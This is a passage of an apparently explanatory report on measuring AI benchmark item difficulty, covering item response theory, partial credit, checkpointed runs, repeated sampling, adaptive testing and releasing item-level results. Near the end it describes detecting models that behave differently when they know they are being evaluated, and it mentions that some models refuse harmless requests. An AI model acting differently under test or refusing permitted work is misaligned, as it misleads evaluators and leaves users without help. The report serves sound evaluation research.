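These results are a strong argument against setting an item's difficulty by its length or its place in the school curriculum. They are weaker evidence about how hard items are for people, since a short question can be very hard and a school grade mostly reflects when pupils learn a topic. The natural counterpart to the models' results would be the share of people who get the item wrong, which none of these measures provides.

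Comparing items within one dataset also lowers the correlation, because their difficulties are more alike than those of items in general. For example, if human and model difficulty correlated at 0.8 across a wide range of items, the correlation would fall to about 0.4 in a dataset with a third of the spread in human difficulty. This may be why human measures look more useful when items vary widely in difficulty. For instance, models solve fewer chess puzzles as the ratings set by human players rise, and they fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

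An expert can probably tell whether a school exercise or a research problem is harder for a model, but can't be relied on to place an item between two AIME problems of similar difficulty. Test-makers need results from models to place items that precisely.

### Items above the best system

Model results can't pin down the difficulty of an item that every model fails. If the best of BenchFill's 12 models fails a new item in all 32 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the item is at least 2.3 logits above that model, but the failures set no upper limit on its difficulty. After only four failures, the item could still be at the model's own level. BenchFill can therefore fill gaps between items that its models sometimes solve, but it can't add an item of known difficulty above them all.

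The other methods give the designer something more to go on, as the table shows.

| Method | Evidence about an item that every system fails |
|---|---|
| Rewriting | A minimum difficulty |
| Expert tiers | The writer's view of who could solve it |
| Sub-questions | Success rates on its parts |
| Hints | How much of the solution systems need |
| Adjustable puzzles | Its size, and the trend on smaller puzzles |
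| Open problems | How many people have tried, and for how long |

Sub-questions, hints and smaller puzzles are the most useful of these for following progress, because their results change as systems improve, even while the full item remains unsolved. Similarly, many of Epoch AI's open problems come with "warm-up" versions that have known solutions. The leading models of January 2026 could generally solve the warm-ups but made little progress on the real problems. A series of versions between the warm-up and the open problem would show how far a system had got, although each would need a known solution.

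## Getting more information from the items at hand

New items take expert time to write, and a tester can often learn more from the ones she already has. She can score the parts of a task separately, run the task many times, or choose which items each system attempts.

### Scoring the parts of a task

A single pass-or-fail mark on a long task discards most of what happened. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 48 computer-science tasks, each made by deleting a research paper's main contribution from its published code. An AI agent has five hours to write a replacement. It passes only if its code meets the target on every measure, such as speed or accuracy, in every hidden test. Most of the targets come from the original code's results.

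The best of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the tasks, and every agent failed 16 of them. Some of those failures were much closer to passing than others. One of the 16 tasks is to speed up a video generator without spoiling the picture. GPT-6 Astra and another agent got the same mark on it, even though GPT-6 Astra's code was faster than the original on every clip and missed the image-quality targets on only two, while the other agent's code was far slower than all the rest.

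Mang and colleagues therefore fed an IRT model both the targets the agent met in each run and the margin between its overall score and the original code's. The margin shows how close a failed run came to succeeding. Where every run met or missed two targets together, they counted the pair as one, which left 115 distinct results to record across the 48 tasks.

Results from the same run are not independent, since an agent that starts with a bad design may miss every target. Treating them as separate items would make the estimates look more precise than they are. The model therefore includes a "run effect" that moves all of a run's results up or down together. This effect is large, with a standard deviation of about two logits.

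Based on the fitted values, the margin alone gives a little over half as much information as one target that the agent has an even chance of meeting. But the model assumes that the margin rises steadily with ability, so it gives the same amount of information on any task, however hard. When a target is five logits too hard, the margin gives about two and a half times as much information as the target does. The assumption fails when agents produce nothing that works, because they then score zero however close they came.

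On the resulting scale, the median task is about as hard as the strongest agent can handle, so the benchmark still has many harder tasks for that agent's successors. It is uncertain how much harder they are, because the estimated difficulty of a target that no run meets depends partly on the prior.

Partial credit can also mislead. Most runs that beat the original code's overall score still missed a target somewhere, so a high score doesn't mean the code is a usable replacement. It helps to compare partial scores with human judgement. For *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of agents in Minecraft, people watched Claude Opus 4.6 play and rated its progress out of five. Their average rating was close to 4 when the model had reached every milestone and below 3 when it had reached none. This is reassuring about the extremes but gives little evidence about the scores in between.

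### Starting partway through

A tester can also divide a long task at checkpoints and start some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already complete. Ruling out a danger can then take far fewer runs.

Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and an evaluator wants 95% confidence that an agent completes it in fewer than one run in 1,000. If she always starts from the beginning, she needs about 3,000 failures in a row. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves that 16 failures are enough if she starts four runs at each step. An agent with equal chances at every step would need to succeed about 18% of the time at each to finish one run in 1,000. Such an agent would fail all 16 runs only about 4% of the time, and an agent with unequal chances would do so even less often.

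The result depends on the agent doing no better in real use than it does from the prepared starting points, which the test cannot check. This assumption can fail when success depends on something that stays the same throughout a real attempt. Suppose an agent has the right tool for a two-step task 10% of the time, and succeeds at each step if and only if it has the tool. Testing the steps separately would show a 10% success rate for each and suggest a 1% chance of completing the task, when the true chance is 10%.

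The saving also shrinks if an agent can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of ten failures at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of it completing all four steps stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the risk stays below 1% for only ten attempts.

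Like a sub-question, a checkpoint reveals the earlier part of the solution, so it can't show whether the agent would have reached that point on its own.

### The price of repeated attempts

If a task has no natural parts, running it many times, as Hu and colleagues did, can reveal a success rate that one attempt would almost certainly miss. A system with success rate p has this chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts:

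1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system's true success rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after about 3,000. One success shows only that the rate is above zero. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between this system and one that succeeds twice in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 23,500 attempts with each.

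Making thousands of attempts at each item is affordable for short questions, but often not for agent tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. At that price, 3,000 attempts at a single task would cost nearly $10,000.

More attempts also help less as the easier items run out. After 100 attempts, a system has almost certainly solved an item on which its success rate is 10%, but there is about a 90% chance that it has failed every attempt at an item on which its rate is 0.1%. A few such items soon account for nearly all the remaining failures. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on 128 mathematics problems. They could forecast a model's average success after many attempts from the distribution of its success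 rates across problems. But they could not measure any single rate much below one divided by the number of attempts, so they could not tell the hardest problems apart.

Within one family of models, the number of attempts needed to solve a given share of problems can measure progress. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale, and found that models in the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A better model reaches the same share with fewer attempts, say a tenth as many.

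All this assumes that a success means the system solved the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts at each problem, the base model got every one right at least once. Random guessing among 30 answers would have a 95% chance of hitting the right one within 89 attempts. For the same reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its repeated-sampling results.

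Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of attempts succeed. They compare two imaginary models that both average 50%. One succeeds half the time on every problem, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the first model scores 99.9% and the second scores 50%. If at least 80% of attempts must succeed, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 50%.

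A high cut-off removes lucky guesses, but it also removes the rare real successes that repeated sampling is meant to find. For early warning, a better cut-off is just above the success rate expected from guessing. On a problem with 30 possible answers, guessing succeeds about 3% of the time, so a cut-off just above that works but would still miss a real success rate of 0.1%. Problems that ask for a proof or a program are more suitable because a correct answer is very hard to guess.

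Repeated attempts can also fail for the same reason. A system may misread a question the same way every time, or the answer key may be wrong. Suppose a system succeeds with one in 1,000 wordings of a question and always fails with the others. Its success rate across wordings is 1 in 1,000, but a tester who picks one wording and tries it 3,000 times will almost certainly see only failures. Varying the wording, tools and hints is therefore more informative than rerunning the same prompt.

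*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives similar overall success curves from either of two assumptions, that the test mixes easy and hard problems or that the results of attempts are correlated, so a tester needs the results for each item to tell which applies.

### Choosing the next item

An adaptive test uses the answers so far to choose the next item, so that a system spends few attempts on items that are much too easy or too hard for it. Hofmann and colleagues designed one such method, Fluid Benchmarking, to track language models during training.

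1. Fit a two-parameter IRT model to existing results from 102 language models, to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination.
2. Give the new model a starting item, which is the same for every model.
3. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
4. Calculate how much information each unused item would give at that ability, and choose the item that would give the most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has answered a set number of items, or until the standard error is small enough.

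A correct answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks and the training runs of six models, with 61 to 94 saved checkpoints per model. They compared it with the usual shortcut, scoring a random subset of the items. The total up-and-down movement in scores averaged 19 times the net change over training with 50 random items, and 6.5 times with 50 adaptively chosen ones. The correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its score, which would be 1 if the score always rose, was 0.62 with the random items and 0.86 with the adaptive ones.

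Using IRT to estimate ability from random items raised this correlation only to 0.69, so most of the improvement came from choosing the items well. The difference was smaller with 500 items, where the correlation was 0.79 for random subsets and 0.88 for adaptive ones.

During the last 30% of training for OLMo 2, a model with seven billion parameters, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. HellaSwag still had items hard enough to show the improvement, but the many easy items in a random sample hid it.

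The method also avoided most faulty items, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. When Hofmann and colleagues ended the test once it reached a fixed precision, a model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway. Any fixed length would therefore have been too long at some points or too short at others.

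*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* applies a similar method to finished models, using item parameters estimated from more than 3,000 of them. The method picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid always using the same ones, and stops when the standard error falls below a chosen limit. On HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from the full-set estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items.

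That is a big saving, but the adaptive test was less precise than reported. The limit on the standard error was 0.1, which should give an average error of about 0.08, but the actual average error was twice that. The advantage also nearly disappears when scores are converted back to ordinary percentages. On HellaSwag, the average error was 2.0 points for the adaptive test and 2.4 for the 100 random items, and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, the random items did slightly better.

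Item parameters also go out of date. When the developers of the adaptive test estimated them from models released before May 2024 and tested later models on ARC, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. A tester who relies on an adaptive test therefore has to rerun the full benchmark on new models from time to time. (Doubts about fitting IRT to small or clustered groups of models apply here too.)

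### Ten questions in place of a thousand

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to eight safety benchmarks, with 192 models and more than 5,000 questions. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look harmful, and tell the truth. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions predicted a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. Ten questions are 1% to 3% of each benchmark.

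Random selection soon caught up, matching or beating the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks with 50 questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds that random subsets often reproduce full benchmark results well but vary from one draw to the next. In Ndzomga's data, for example, rankings from 20 random tasks out of the 50 in SWE-bench had an average correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, but the worst draw had a correlation of only 0.70. Adaptive testing is most useful when items are so expensive that the tester can run only a few.

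Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three traits underlying the eight benchmarks, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and they recommend reporting them separately. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model that ranked high on one benchmark often ranked low on another. All three traits describe how a model tends to behave, so a short test of refusals can't show how close a model is to being able to carry out a dangerous task.

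IRT can also help detect a model that behaves differently during testing than in ordinary use. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones may have a normal total score but an improbable pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. Checking for improbable patterns caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on some questions, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, but comparing a model's ability estimate with an earlier one caught most of the rest. These models were following simple instructions, and a model that was trying to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

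### Keeping easy items and publishing the results

The pattern check needs easy items as well as hard ones, which is one reason to keep items that the leading systems have solved. Easy items also help link a new version of a test to the old scale and measure small models and early training checkpoints. With adaptive testing, keeping easy items takes little extra compute, because a strong system will rarely have to answer them.

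Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, and the remaining tasks still ranked agents well. Running fewer tasks saves money, but a tester who permanently drops the hard ones will soon have nothing left to measure better agents with. Ndzomga accepts that a large jump in ability requires rerunning the full benchmark.

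All of these methods need a record of which system solved which item. Every evaluation produces this record, but most testers publish only the total. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to release a table with one row per attempt, listing the agent, the task, the result, the date and the software around the model.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for a fuller record that includes the question, the test conditions and the model's response. Its OpenEval archive shows that this is feasible, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. However, some datasets have results from only 11 models, too few to estimate item difficulty reliably.

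The main objection is that developers could train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. A table like Ndzomga's avoids most of this risk because it can list tasks by number without revealing their content. Readers can use such a table to find a gap in difficulty, but they can't tell whether an unsolved item is hard or faulty. For private tests, especially those of dangerous capabilities, the best compromise is probably to publish the numbered results and let a few independent auditors read the questions.

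### Where there is nothing to choose from

Adaptive testing can only select from existing items. On Test B, whose hundred items are evenly spaced, the 20 items closest to a system of ability 0 give 47% of the test's information. On Test A, every item is five logits away from that system, so any 20 items give just one-fifth of an already tiny total, and using only 20 raises the standard error from 1.23 to about 2.7.

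Ndzomga ran into this problem with SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming tasks, only four of which had been solved by between 30% and 70% of earlier agents. Rankings from those four correlated at 0.74 with the full ranking, compared with at least 0.90 for his method on the other seven benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues describe a similar limit at the top of the scale, where their method can't choose sensibly among items that none of the original 102 models solved.

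Partial credit and checkpoints do the most to fill a gap, because one part of a hard task may be of intermediate difficulty. But they help only if the task has such a part and systems can reach it. Repeated attempts help only where a system occasionally succeeds, and the number of attempts needed rises about 2.7-fold with each additional logit of difficulty.
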